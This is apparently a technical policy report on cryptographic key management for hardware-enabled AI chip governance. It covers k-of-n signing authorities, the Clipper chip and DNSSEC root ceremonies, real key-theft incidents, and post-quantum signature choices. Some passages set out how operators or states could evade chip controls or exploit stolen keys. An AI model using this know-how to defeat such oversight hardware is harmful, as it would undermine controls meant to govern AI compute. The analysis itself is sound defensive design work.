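Supporters of chip security features mostly point to smuggling. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months. It argues that the Commerce Department can't keep up and that location verification would close the gap. On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 to advance the Chip Security Act, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, said it would build on the best existing security practices and encourage new technologies. In a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement, the chair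 of the House's China committee said the Act would "make it harder to steal from us".

These arguments support tracking chips but don't address Nvidia's concern about creating a single point of failure. That concern has some historical support. In 2015, the network equipment company Juniper disclosed that intruders had altered its firewall software. The software used Dual_EC_DRBG, which had a weakness that another party may have created for its own use. Researchers found that the intruders had exploited this weakness by replacing a constant in Juniper's version with their own, which could let them decrypt customers' traffic.

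Nvidia's main historical example, the Clipper chip, fits less well. The US government introduced this encryption chip in 1993 and planned to keep copies of the chips' keys so that investigators could decrypt messages. A year later, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could fake the data investigators needed. Only a 16-bit checksum protected it, so a computer could find a working fake in about 65,000 tries. This flaw let users evade the control but didn't let outsiders take it over. Pairing could fail in the same way if its lock were weak, but it doesn't require anyone to keep copies of users' keys.

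Pairing alone also differs from a remote kill switch, because the owner knows about the pairing before buying the accelerator, and the accelerator needs only the guard beside it to start. Nvidia could still object that the owner can't turn the pairing off, though its parking-brake comparison applies more directly to a guard that needs regular operating licenses. With an open guard design, the Chinese regulator could examine the guard, but it would still have to trust Nvidia about the accelerator.

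## Who could hold the keys of a governance authority?

A guard can limit what a dishonest chipmaker can do, but it will install any rule update that has the right signatures. The governance key authority signs those updates, approves pairings and, in some designs, issues the operating licenses that keep accelerators running. A chipmaker, a government, an international body or a group of rivals could fill this role. The harm any of them could do depends partly on which keys the role requires.

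### Signing keys or copies of device keys

The authority signs pairing approvals, operating licenses and rule updates, which change the guards' firmware. It needs only its private keys to sign them, and the devices need only the matching public keys to verify the signatures.

The authority could also keep a copy of every device's identity key, perhaps to restore guards whose memory had failed. A million 32-byte keys take up only 32 megabytes, so a thief could copy them all onto a memory card.

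| | A thief copies the device keys | A thief copies a signing key |
|---|---|---|
| New powers | Sign false statements as any guard, or build imitation guards for stolen accelerators | Sign false approvals, licenses or updates |
| Recorded traffic | The thief can recover link keys that guards encrypted for each other, and read the traffic | The thief can't read it |
| Evidence | None | Every false approval is a signed file that someone has to load into a device |
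| Keys to replace | One in every device | The authority's own |

The key for rule updates is the most dangerous signing key, because a thief could use it to sign firmware that leaks customers' data. The guard should therefore keep its identity key in a circuit that can sign with the key but can't output it, so that even properly signed firmware can't copy it. Using a different signing key for each kind of file would also limit the damage from a theft, because someone who stole the pairing key could move accelerators between guards but couldn't change the rules.

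### The Clipper chip's two escrow agents

The Clipper chip, whose keys the US government planned to keep, shows what holding device keys involves. The government intended to split each chip's key between two escrow agents, so that investigators with a court order would need both agents to decrypt a phone call. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who later helped review the chip's secret encryption algorithm at the government's request, described the planned programming procedure in April 1993:

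1. One officer from each escrow agent enters a vault at the company Mykotronx, which contains a laptop and equipment for programming about 300 chips per session.
2. Each officer types a secret random 80-bit number into the laptop.
3. The laptop combines both numbers with each chip's serial number to compute two 80-bit parts. It combines the parts to get the chip's key.
4. The laptop writes the first parts to one floppy disk, the second parts to another and the complete keys to a third.
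5. The third disk supplies the keys for the chips. Each officer leaves with one disk of parts, and the staff destroy everything else, possibly including the laptop.

The laptop combined the parts with XOR, an operation that gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. If the parts are 0110 and 1101, the key is 1011. Someone with only the first part learns nothing about the key, because every possible key has a second part that would produce it.

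The vault was a weak point because every complete key existed there for a while, and anyone who secretly kept both typed numbers could recompute a whole session's keys. Critics also objected that both agents, the standards agency NIST and an office of the Treasury Department, were part of the executive branch, so two signatures from one administration could release any key. Under the attorney general's rules, a suspect couldn't get evidence thrown out on the grounds that officials had ignored the release procedure. A chip's key never changed, so once released, it could also decrypt that phone's earlier and later calls.

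The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, despite a petition against it with tens of thousands of signatures. By July, Vice President Al Gore had offered to consider other systems, including ones with private escrow agents. Few people outside the government bought the main Clipper product, a phone made by AT&T, and the program had effectively ended by 1996. NIST withdrew the standard in 2015.

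Clipper needed copies of the keys because its purpose was decryption. A governance authority only has to issue authorizations, so it can avoid the risks of keeping such copies.

### Four possible holders

| Holder | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Already signs firmware for millions of devices | Adds these powers to the ones it has over the accelerator |
| One government | Can back its decisions with laws and inspections | Can shut down a foreign rival's or a domestic critic's hardware |
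| International body | Doesn't belong to one state | Its host country can pressure its staff or seize its equipment |
| Group of rivals | Members can block each other's abuses | Members may fail to agree on anything |

A chipmaker could start soonest, but it would profit from some of its decisions, such as which replacement guards to approve. A single government could reasonably hold the keys for domestic rules. Aarne and Petrie consider a license from the government where a device operates, but warn that this would give the government much more power over individual users. The Chip Security Act would give the US Commerce Department location records but no key for such licenses.

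Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers trusted to enforce rules between rival states. An international body could still set the design standard, oversee production and keep the registry, as Aarne and Petrie propose, without holding the keys. The rival states would then do the signing themselves.

### Counting signatures

FlexHEG lets a group share control by requiring signatures from at least k of n named parties. Petrie and Aarne give the guard's check as a short program:

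1. The guard computes a hash of the new firmware.
2. It looks up the first signer in its stored list. If the signer isn't listed, or the guard has already counted that signer, the guard skips the signature.
3. Otherwise, it checks the signature using the hash and the signer's stored public key. If the signature is valid, it counts that signer.
4. It moves on to the next signature. It accepts the update as soon as the count reaches k, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

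Suppose k is 3, and an update arrives with two signatures from party A, one from an unlisted party, and one each from B and C. The guard counts A once, skips the unlisted party, and accepts the update after checking C's signature. One weakness is that the program counts names without comparing keys, so a party whose key was listed under two names could vote twice. All the parties should therefore inspect the list before the guards leave the factory.

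The number of signatures required can depend on the action. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a setting within a fixed range. For example, with seven parties, new firmware might need five signatures, and changing a training limit within an agreed range might need four.

An update can also change the list of signers or the value of k. The parties need this ability to replace a member that has lost its key, but five of the seven could also use an ordinary update to expel the other two. Requiring six signatures for changes to the list would prevent this. If such changes required all seven, the others could never replace a member that had lost its key. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues left it to future research to address lost or stolen signing keys and the effects of letting updates change who votes.

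### One key shared among several holders

In k-of-n approval as Petrie and Aarne describe it, each party has its own key. The alternative is a threshold signature, where the parties hold shares of a single private key. A large enough group of them can sign without ever assembling the key.

The toy RSA key from the start, with public numbers 33 and 3 and private number 7, shows how this works. Split the 7 into shares of 3 and 4. To sign the number 4, the first holder raises it to the 3rd power, which gives 64, and divides by 33 to get the remainder 31. The second holder raises 4 to the 4th power, which gives 256, and divides by 33 to get the remainder 25. Anyone can then multiply 31 by 25, which gives 775, and divide by 33 to get the remainder 16, the same signature that the whole key produced.

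Here both holders have to take part. To let any two of three holders use a secret, a designer can make it the height of a straight line at x = 0. If the secret is 5, the designer can choose the line 5 + 3x and give each holder one of its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the secret. One holder can't tell which line is right, because many lines pass through a single point. Schemes that require more than two holders use curves, and real schemes do the arithmetic with remainders so that fewer shares than required reveal nothing about the secret.

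| | Separate signatures | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| What a device stores | n public keys and the number k | One public key |
| What a signature shows | Which parties approved | In most schemes, only that enough of them did |
| Changing a holder | Every device needs a new list | The holders make new shares, and the devices stay the same |
| Leftover risk | Devices that miss the change still accept the old signers | Former holders who kept enough old shares can still sign |

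Rival states would probably prefer separate signatures for rule updates, because each would want proof of who had approved a change. A threshold signature suits pairing approvals better, since the accelerator has little protected memory and the illustrative pairing protocol permanently stores a single authority key there.

### How many signers are enough?

More signers make it harder to steal control of the authority but also harder to get anything signed. Suppose each signer is available when needed with probability 0.95, and an attacker controls each signer with probability 0.05. If the signers are independent, the probability that exactly j of n are available is:

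C(n, j) × 0.95^j × 0.05^(n − j)

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j signers from n. For a 5-of-7 rule, the chances that exactly five, six and seven signers are available are 4.1, 25.7 and 69.8 percent, which add up to 99.6 percent. Swapping 0.95 and 0.05 gives the chance that an attacker controls at least five signers, which is about 0.0006 percent.

| Rule | Authority can act | Attacker can sign | Refusals that block a signature |
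|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 95% | 5% | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 2 |
| 3-of-3 | 85.7% | 0.01% | 1 |
| 5-of-7 | 99.6% | 0.0006% | 3 |
| 7-of-7 | 69.8% | Less than 1 in a billion | 1 |

The 5-of-7 rule does better than 2-of-3 on both measures, since approval takes five signers instead of two and blocking takes three instead of two. But under any rule, the number of signers needed to approve something plus the number needed to block it is one more than the total number of signers, so a group that makes approval harder without adding signers also makes blocking easier.

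The probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 are illustrative. The assumption that signers act independently matters more, and it fails when several of them answer to one state. A single government order could make a ministry, a national laboratory and two chip companies in the same country all sign or all refuse. The next table applies the 5-of-7 rule when one state's signers act together, again with a 5 percent chance that they are unavailable and a 5 percent chance that an attacker, or the state itself, misuses them.

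| Signers answering to the same state | Authority can act | Attacker can sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 0.0006% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.006% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 95.0% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 95.0% | 5% |

Each additional signer under the state's control makes subversion roughly ten times as likely. A state that controls three signers can block everything, and if it controls five, the other two add no protection. There is a similar problem if all the signers keep their keys in the same model of HSM, because one flaw could expose every key.

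### The internet's root key

The internet has used shared control of an important key since 2010. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into network addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect false answers. A root key signs the working keys for the top level of the system. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, operates the root key through its affiliate PTI, and the company Verisign operates the working keys.

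IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) divides control among several groups:

| Group | What they control | How many must take part |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto officers | Keys to safe deposit boxes, which hold the credentials that activate the HSM | 3 of 7 |
| Recovery key share holders | Shares of the key that encrypts the root key's backups | 5 of 7 |
| PTI staff | The buildings, the HSMs and the encrypted backups | Can't activate the HSM without the officers |

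The officers and share holders must come from separate organizations outside ICANN, PTI and Verisign. Each HSM holds the whole root key, so signing doesn't use a threshold signature. The recovery shares, however, work like the points on the line.

According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, PTI usually holds a signing ceremony four times a year. At a typical ceremony, at least three officers take out their credentials and insert them into the HSM one at a time. The HSM signs the working keys for a three-month period while the officers stay in the room, and shutting down the HSM deactivates the root key. ICANN streams the ceremonies online so anyone can watch.

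This arrangement makes secret use of the key difficult but wouldn't stop an open seizure. The activation credentials have to be stored at the site, and IANA's policy publishes the PIN for all the smartcards (11223344). Both sites are in the United States, so a US government willing to break open the boxes in public wouldn't need any officer's consent. Rivals that share a governance authority should each keep their keys in their own country.

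Losing access to the keys has caused more trouble than theft. In February 2020, a safe that wouldn't open delayed a ceremony by several days. Weeks later, the pandemic kept the officers from traveling. Signatures normally can't expire more than 180 days ahead, but IANA changed its policy that April so that PTI could sign further ahead in a disaster and lock the extra signatures away until they were due. Both key operators and their executives have to agree to this. A governance authority could store extra licenses in the same way, though anyone who stole them could keep devices running against the authority's wishes.

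Changing the DNS root key is slow. PTI generated a successor in April 2023 but abandoned it because new HSMs required a different key. It generated that key in April 2024. IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) describes a plan to keep the new key on standby for nearly two years after it first appeared in the DNS in January 2025. Servers that update automatically had to detect the key for 30 days before trusting it. According to ICANN, more than 95 percent of the servers that report their status had adopted the key before the change.

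ICANN switched to the new key on October 11, 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) relays ICANN's announcement that the switch had gone as planned, although ICANN was investigating reports of affected systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027. A guard processor stored in a warehouse throughout such a change would still trust only the old key.

The root key's procedure would be too slow for repairs, which might require about four new pairing approvals a day in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. The authority could use two levels of keys, as DNSSEC does. A closely guarded root key would certify working keys every few months, and a duty team would use the working keys for daily approvals.

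### Vetoes and expiry dates

Unlike DNSSEC's officers, who carry out an agreed routine, a governance authority's signers would also have to decide what the rules should be, so they would disagree more often. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must sign each rule update, so each can veto a rule aimed at it. Under majority voting, the other states could vote to slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses. If k of n signers must approve an update, blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals, not n − k as Aarne and Petrie say. Under a 5-of-7 rule, two refusals still leave the five signers needed to pass it.

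A veto lets the approver most willing to accept risk decide how strict the rules can be. This problem gets worse as the group grows, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states share one approver's seat.

Each update would also expire, perhaps after three months, and the guard would then lock the accelerator until the operator installed a newer one. Otherwise operators could ignore stricter rules. But an approver that had secretly broken the guards on its own chips could then refuse to sign anything and shut down everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers extend the current rules. With three approvers, the choices are:

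| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Who can stop all the chips by refusing | Who can secretly keep using the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | All three together | Any one |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 of 3 | Any one | Only all three together |

The last column matters because an approving state could publicly sign a stricter update, then secretly sign an extension of the old rules for its own data centers. Requiring two of three approvers to sign looks like the best compromise, but two approvers could still threaten the third. Remote checks of the guards' firmware would catch some secret extensions, unless the state claimed that the chips had been lost in transit.

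The same tradeoff applies to operating licenses for individual owners. Petrie and colleagues point out that the only reliable way to turn off a chip remotely is to let its license expire, because the owner can block any shutdown command. If a license from any one of several governments is enough, an owner's chips stop only if all of them refuse to issue one. But one lenient government could then license a project that all the others considered dangerous. If every government has to sign the license, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing.

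### Rules that nobody can revoke

A guard whose rules or license had expired could fall back to a baseline ruleset, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights, instead of locking completely. The baseline might allow any work on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside, and specific workloads the authority had permanently approved, such as running a certain model with its safeguards on. Petrie and Aarne also describe a version that partly slows the accelerator.

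With a baseline, refusing to sign would do less harm because a hospital, for example, could keep running an approved model through a long dispute. States might therefore accept a k-of-n rule without a veto. However, Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being indefinitely unable to develop frontier AI.

A baseline that can't be revoked can't be reliably repaired either. If a bug let operators join many small clusters into a large one, owners could refuse the fix and keep using the bug. A model that looked safe when the authority approved it might also turn out to be dangerous. The right level is hard to choose, since a generous baseline leaves little to govern and a strict one gives owners little protection. Aarne and Petrie think it would be hard for early versions of FlexHEG to support a baseline at all, but designers could perhaps add one later.

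Making updates optional would be a simpler way to protect owners from abusive new rules, because they would install only updates that gave them more freedom. But the authority then couldn't respond to a newly discovered danger or force anyone to fix a security flaw.

### Lost keys and pressure on signers

An authority with a 5-of-7 rule can survive the loss of two keys, but with the same probabilities as before, its chance of being able to act falls from 99.6 percent to 96.7 percent after one loss and 77.4 percent after two. The remaining keyholders should therefore replace a lost key quickly.

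IANA requires the recovery share holders to prove in a yearly inventory that they still have their shares. It also has procedures for losing two to four of the seven shares, and for losing more. If an HSM still holds the complete key, it can issue a new set of shares. An authority with separate signatures has no such machine, so a signer who wants protection against loss has to keep backups and guard each one.

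A government could order a signer to approve something and forbid it to tell anyone. Spreading the signers across countries helps only if no single state can compel k of them. The guards could also refuse an update until it had been in a public log for two weeks, which would give the other signers time to notice it and sign a cancellation. Urgent security fixes would need a faster route, such as signatures from all the parties.

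### Proving that nobody signed

Anyone can confirm that a party signed an update by checking the signature. Petrie and Aarne warn that proving a party did not sign one would probably require evidence from every device that contains the party's private key. An HSM could keep a numbered record of everything it signs, but a second HSM with the same key could have signed an update that does not appear in that record. The party would have to show that the key had never left a known set of machines, including backups, and produce the records from all of them.

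Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key inside a guard processor that puts a serial number or timestamp on everything it signs. The processor would refuse to sign two updates with conflicting serial numbers or timestamps. They leave the details for further research. The idea doesn't help if a copy of the key exists elsewhere.

A k-of-n rule reduces the number of parties that need to supply this proof. If three parties in a 5-of-7 authority can show that they didn't sign an update, the update has at most four signatures, so no guard will accept it. In general, proof from n − k + 1 parties is enough.

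This kind of proof would be useful when chips go missing. Suppose a country reports that it has lost 1,000 accelerators in shipping, and its rivals suspect that they are in a secret data center. If the accelerators need licenses to operate and their guards are intact, proof that nobody has issued licenses for them would show that they can't be running. Proof from one government is enough if every government has to sign each license, but if any government can issue one alone, they all have to supply proof, including the country that reported the loss.

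## What can be recovered after a key is stolen or an algorithm weakens?

A thief can copy a key and leave the original in place, so its owner may keep using it for months without noticing. What the owner can repair depends on how many devices trust the key and whether anyone can still change what those devices trust. A weakened algorithm can do more damage than a theft because it may expose every key used with it at once.

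### Stolen keys ranked by reach

The table starts with the theft that affects the fewest devices.

| Stolen key | What the thief could falsely claim | How someone might notice | What restores trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link key | That forged traffic came from a device on the link | A later signature over the traffic doesn't match | A restart, which creates new link keys |
| Secret shared by one pair | That an imitation is the accelerator's guard | The accelerator is missing at an inspection | Re-pairing with a new secret |
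| One device's identity key | Anything the device could sign, such as its location or firmware | The same identity answers from two places | Revocation, then new firmware or a new chip |
| Batch or class key | That any device belongs to the batch | More devices answer than the factory made | New keys in every device, by firmware update if the design allows it |
| Intermediate certificate authority's key | That a device nobody inspected is genuine | A certificate has no match in the inspectors' tables | Revocation, then new certificates for the real devices |
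| Governance root key | That the authority approved a pairing, license or rule | An approval is missing from the public log | A replacement key, or new hardware if devices can't accept one |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that revocation keeps stolen keys from creating permanent vulnerabilities. This is true for statements a device sends to an inspector, who can stop believing them, but not for an accelerator that a smuggler is already running with an imitation guard, because the revocation will never reach that accelerator.

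### One device's identity

It is unclear how well Nvidia's H100 protects its identity key, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out.

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere showed that someone with physical access to a server could obtain keys that Intel processors use to certify that software is protected. With such a key, an operator could pass off unprotected software as protected. Intel and AMD replied that their designs aren't meant to stop this kind of physical attack. The operator of a governed server has physical access every day, so the guard's enclosure would have to provide the physical protection that these processors lack.

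Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send frequent "all OK" signals, so that someone can investigate any that go silent. This would catch an operator who took a guard to a laboratory for a week, but not one who already had the key and could sign the signals elsewhere.

The repair depends on which of the device's keys the thief has. If a bug in the main firmware leaks that firmware's DICE key, the maker can release a fixed version, which gets a new key. Inspectors then stop accepting the old version's fingerprint. If the thief has the root key, they can compute the new key too, so the owner needs a new chip.

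### Keys that many devices trust

In July 2024, the security company Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models had shipped with start-up checks controlled by a test key labeled "DO NOT TRUST". It called the problem PKfail. The key's private half had leaked, so anyone who had it could make those computers accept malicious start-up software until a firmware update replaced the key. An accelerator maker could make the same mistake by leaving a test authority's key in production chips. Inspectors could catch it by comparing the key in a few finished chips with the published one.

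An eSIM is a chip built into a phone or other device that serves as its SIM card. In July 2025, the Polish company Security Explorations announced that it had obtained the private key behind one eSIM chip's certificate and used it to download mobile operators' subscriber profiles in readable form. The key belonged to a single chip, but the operators' servers would accept any chip with a valid certificate. Class binding would expose accelerators to the same kind of theft.

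### A certificate authority's key

In October 2026, a researcher obtained the private keys of eight intermediate certificate authorities belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company that issued certificates for websites. He proved he had them by signing the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each key. Jackson (2026), in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, explains that a thief with any one of the keys could have impersonated any website.

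Firefox and Chrome blocked the eight authorities on October 17, the day Wayne reported them. Apple followed on October 19 and Microsoft on October 20. Many other programs ignore revocation lists and needed software updates. On Macs, a built-in command-line tool kept accepting the certificates even after the operating system blocked them. MK reports in *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system* that the flaw ended eMudhra's website certificate business.

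A chipmaker in eMudhra's position wouldn't have to replace its devices. The thief would have the key that signed the devices' certificates, but not the devices' own private keys, so a new authority could certify the same public keys. But real certificates would be hard to tell from the thief's, which can carry false dates. If inspectors had made tables of the devices' public keys at the factory before the theft, the new authority could avoid this problem by certifying only the keys in those tables. A chipmaker without such tables might have to examine every device.

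### The governance root

If a thief steals one signing key from a 5-of-7 authority, the other signers can replace it as they would a lost key. A thief with five keys can do anything the authority can, including removing the honest signers from the list. The honest signers then need some way to reach the devices that doesn't depend on the stolen keys.

Intel's Boot Guard, which checks a computer's start-up firmware, relies on keys that can't be replaced if they are stolen. The manufacturer can program them into a machine only once, according to Purism's *No Central Signing Keys in PureBoot*. In 2023, intruders leaked Boot Guard keys belonging to the computer maker MSI. Purism sells computers that let owners choose their own keys, but on a governed server this would let the operator approve its own guard.

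A safer remedy is to put hashes of several root keys in the chip at manufacture, each with a fuse that can disable it. Caliptra does this for the keys that sign a chipmaker's firmware. The authority could keep a spare key in another country, under different signers, and use it only to disable the stolen one. Until the stolen key is disabled, the limit on re-pairings would contain the damage.

### How revocations reach an isolated site

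Some data centers are air-gapped, which means that they have no connection to outside networks. Such sites can check Nvidia GPUs against a local key table, but the table becomes outdated as soon as someone steals a key. No published guard design appears to explain how such a site would receive revocations. It could work as follows:

1. The authority signs a list of revoked certificates and gives it a number, say 58.
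2. A courier takes the list to the site on a disk, and the operator's management software copies it to every guard.
3. Each guard checks the signature, rejects the list if its number is lower than the one it has stored, and otherwise saves it.
4. Each guard signs a receipt for list 58, and the courier takes the receipts back.

The operator could leave the disk unused. If the guards need operating licenses, the authority can write "list 58 or later" into the next license, and a guard without that list will stop when its current license runs out. A license could cover a fixed amount of computing instead of a number of days, so the guard wouldn't need a trustworthy clock. Without licenses, the authority would learn about the problem only from the missing receipts and would have to send an inspector.

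If a courier delivers the revocation list monthly, the site could go on trusting a stolen key for up to a month after its revocation. Browsers took at most three days to respond in the eMudhra case. With named-partner binding, each accelerator deals with a single guard, so only the guards need the list.

### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

If an algorithm weakens enough, an attacker can compute a private key from the public one instead of having to steal it. A governed system would make this easier, because the tables and logs that let outsiders audit it would also list every device's public key.

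On December 2, 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as saying the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and they are withholding their methods. They plan to move their own systems by mid-2027 to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. They say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

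Neither statement names the weak algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) looks for clues in guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published the same day. The NSA tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and it accepts P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA for root keys when they update infrastructure. The most widely used curve it leaves out is P-256, which has 256-bit keys. Valsorda concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought.

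Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, is less sure how bad the problem is. He notes that Chrome will stop trusting P-256 for intermediate authorities but will still accept it for individual websites. This suggests that an attack is possible but expensive, since a stolen intermediate key is worth far more than one website's key. Soghoian's understanding, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), is that outsiders can't settle the question because the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret.

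An expensive attack on a guard could still be worthwhile. If one guard manages eight accelerators worth $30,000 each, its private key unlocks $240,000 worth of hardware. Nvidia's H100 and Caliptra use P-384, which the NSA accepts for now. OpenTitan's attestation keys use P-256, so anyone building a guard from OpenTitan today should switch them to P-384. P-384 is only a temporary fix, because a large quantum computer could break RSA and all elliptic-curve cryptography.

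### Hash-based signatures

A hash-based signature relies only on a hash function being hard to reverse. Suppose the authority will need to sign a single yes or no. It picks two long random numbers and publishes the hash of each. To sign "yes" it reveals the first number, and to sign "no" it reveals the second. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed number and comparing the result with the published hash. A real scheme signs a whole message in a similar way.

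Each set of secret numbers, called a one-time key, can safely sign only one message, because signing another would reveal more of the numbers and might let someone combine them to forge a signature. LMS, a standard scheme, therefore puts many one-time keys under one public key. The version in Caliptra has 32,768 one-time keys and produces signatures of about 1,600 bytes. The signer must never use a one-time key twice, even after restoring an HSM from a backup.

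This limit makes LMS a poor choice for a device that signs a challenge every time it starts, but LMS suits a governance root. If the root certifies new working keys four times a year, 32,768 signatures will last for thousands of years. LMS also suits firmware signing. Stern (2026) lists LMS and a similar scheme, XMSS, as the NSA's choices for signing software and firmware on national security systems.

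### ML-DSA and the November lattice results

ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, can sign as often as a device needs. It hides its private key in equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret numbers are 3 and 5, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17. Then 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 is 41, which leaves 7, but the public key gives 8. The sum 4 × 3 + 1 × 5 is 17, which leaves 0, but the public key gives 16. School algebra would reveal the 3 and the 5 if the answers were exact, but nobody knows a fast way to find a thousand or more secret numbers from answers with small errors.

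Mathematicians call this a lattice problem. ML-DSA reuses the same multipliers in a regular pattern, in blocks of 256, to keep its keys small. This pattern makes the lattice structured.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results that an internal Claude model had found about lattices. The main one is a quantum algorithm that exploits this kind of structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, some of whom had received the results two weeks earlier. For a fixed number of blocks of size n, the algorithm's running time grows roughly like:

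n^(c × log n), where c is a constant

If c were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 would multiply the work by 2^17, compared with 2^256 if the time grew like 2^n. Scaling up the blocks therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

This does not break ML-DSA, whose stronger versions use more blocks and keep n at 256. According to CIRG, attacking even the smallest version this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, and older attacks would need vastly less computation, though they are also far out of reach. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers, and none on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the case for using them.

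CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but doesn't know whether improvements will make the standards any easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, using the highest security level that each application can support, and designing systems so that operators can quickly replace an algorithm. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It told organizations to speed up their transition, starting with high-risk systems. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

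ML-DSA is therefore a sound choice for identity keys now but a risky one for a root that nobody can change. A chip designed this year may have to withstand ten more years of research into attacks. CIRG also mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices. These attacks need only ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already reported a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme.

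### Requiring two kinds of signature

A hybrid signature scheme uses two algorithms based on different mathematics. The device must require both signatures, because if it accepted either one, an attacker would need to break only the weaker algorithm.

Suppose one algorithm has a 10 percent chance of failing within ten years, the other has a 5 percent chance, and the failures are independent. The chance that both fail is 0.5 percent. If the device accepted either signature, the failure of at least one algorithm would be enough to allow a forgery, and the chance of that is 14.5 percent.

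Using two signatures adds little data to a start-up check. A P-384 signature takes 96 bytes and the largest version of ML-DSA takes 4,627, so a guard would send less than 5 kilobytes. The greater burden is the extra code, which auditors have to check, and the extra private key, because losing either key stops the signer from signing. A hybrid of P-384 and ML-DSA would mainly protect against an unexpected weakness in lattice mathematics before large quantum computers arrive. A hybrid of LMS and ML-DSA would also protect against one afterward, but only for signers that can keep count of the signatures they make.

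### A symmetric secret for replacing algorithms

Dyer, Femrite and colleagues (2024), in *Cryptographically Assured Information Flow*, designed hardware called CAIF for devices that may be out of reach for decades, such as satellites. Its long-term security depends only on symmetric cryptography, so the owner can install a new signature algorithm even after the old one has failed:

1. In a shielded room, the device authority sends a new device a random seed. The device's first program combines the seed with the device's identifier to get a long-lived secret, which the authority can also compute.
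2. The program encrypts the secret so that only one other program, the distributor, can read it. A fuse or switch then stops the first program from ever running again.
3. Years later, the authority sends the device a program that uses a new signature algorithm. The distributor derives a key from the long-lived secret and the new program's fingerprint. The hardware releases this key only to a program with that fingerprint.
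4. The new program generates a key pair with the new algorithm and uses the derived key to send proof of it to the authority.
5. The authority derives the same key, checks the proof and signs a certificate.

An attacker who had broken every old signature algorithm still couldn't imitate the device in step 4 without the long-lived secret. Dyer and colleagues checked the protocol with an automated analysis tool, assuming an attacker who could run any program on the device. They were still building the hardware on FPGAs and had not yet worked out how to make the device stop accepting the old algorithm. They expected that counters that can only increase would be enough, and a governed accelerator would already have one in its fuses.

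The drawback is that the authority has to store a secret for every device, as the makers of SIM cards and SecurID did. Dyer and colleagues suggest deriving these secrets from one group seed to simplify storage, but a thief who stole the group seed could compute them all. Rival governments could each supply their own seed and have the device combine them, so that a thief would have to steal every seed. They could also keep the seeds offline, since they would need them only to replace an algorithm.

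An accelerator and its guard can also use a symmetric secret without giving anyone a copy. They could agree on one during pairing and add it to the formula for their link key:

link key = KDF(fresh shared secret, pair's long-lived secret, other inputs)

Someone who later computed the guard's private key from its public key still could not start the accelerator. The pair should agree on their shared secret inside a watched factory, because anyone who recorded the exchange might be able to break it later. The shared secret protects existing pairs, but not the guard's statements to outsiders or any later re-pairing.

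| | Hash-based (LMS) | ML-DSA | Hybrid | Long-lived symmetric secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must stay secure | A hash function | Structured lattices | At least one of the two algorithms | Symmetric cryptography and every copy of the secret |
| Main weakness | The signer must never reuse a one-time key | Lattice attacks may improve | More code and more keys to manage | Outsiders can't check it |
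| Best use | Governance root and firmware | Device identity | Device identity during the transition | Existing pairs, and replacing a failed algorithm |

### A root burned into hardware now

A chip whose design begins now might ship in 2029 and still be in use in 2034. The part nobody can change should therefore be as small as possible and rely on the oldest mathematics. A chipmaker could verify firmware with an LMS check built into the silicon and leave ML-DSA to the firmware, where an update can replace it. Caliptra 2.0 can already require two signatures on its firmware, one using P-384 and the other using LMS or ML-DSA.

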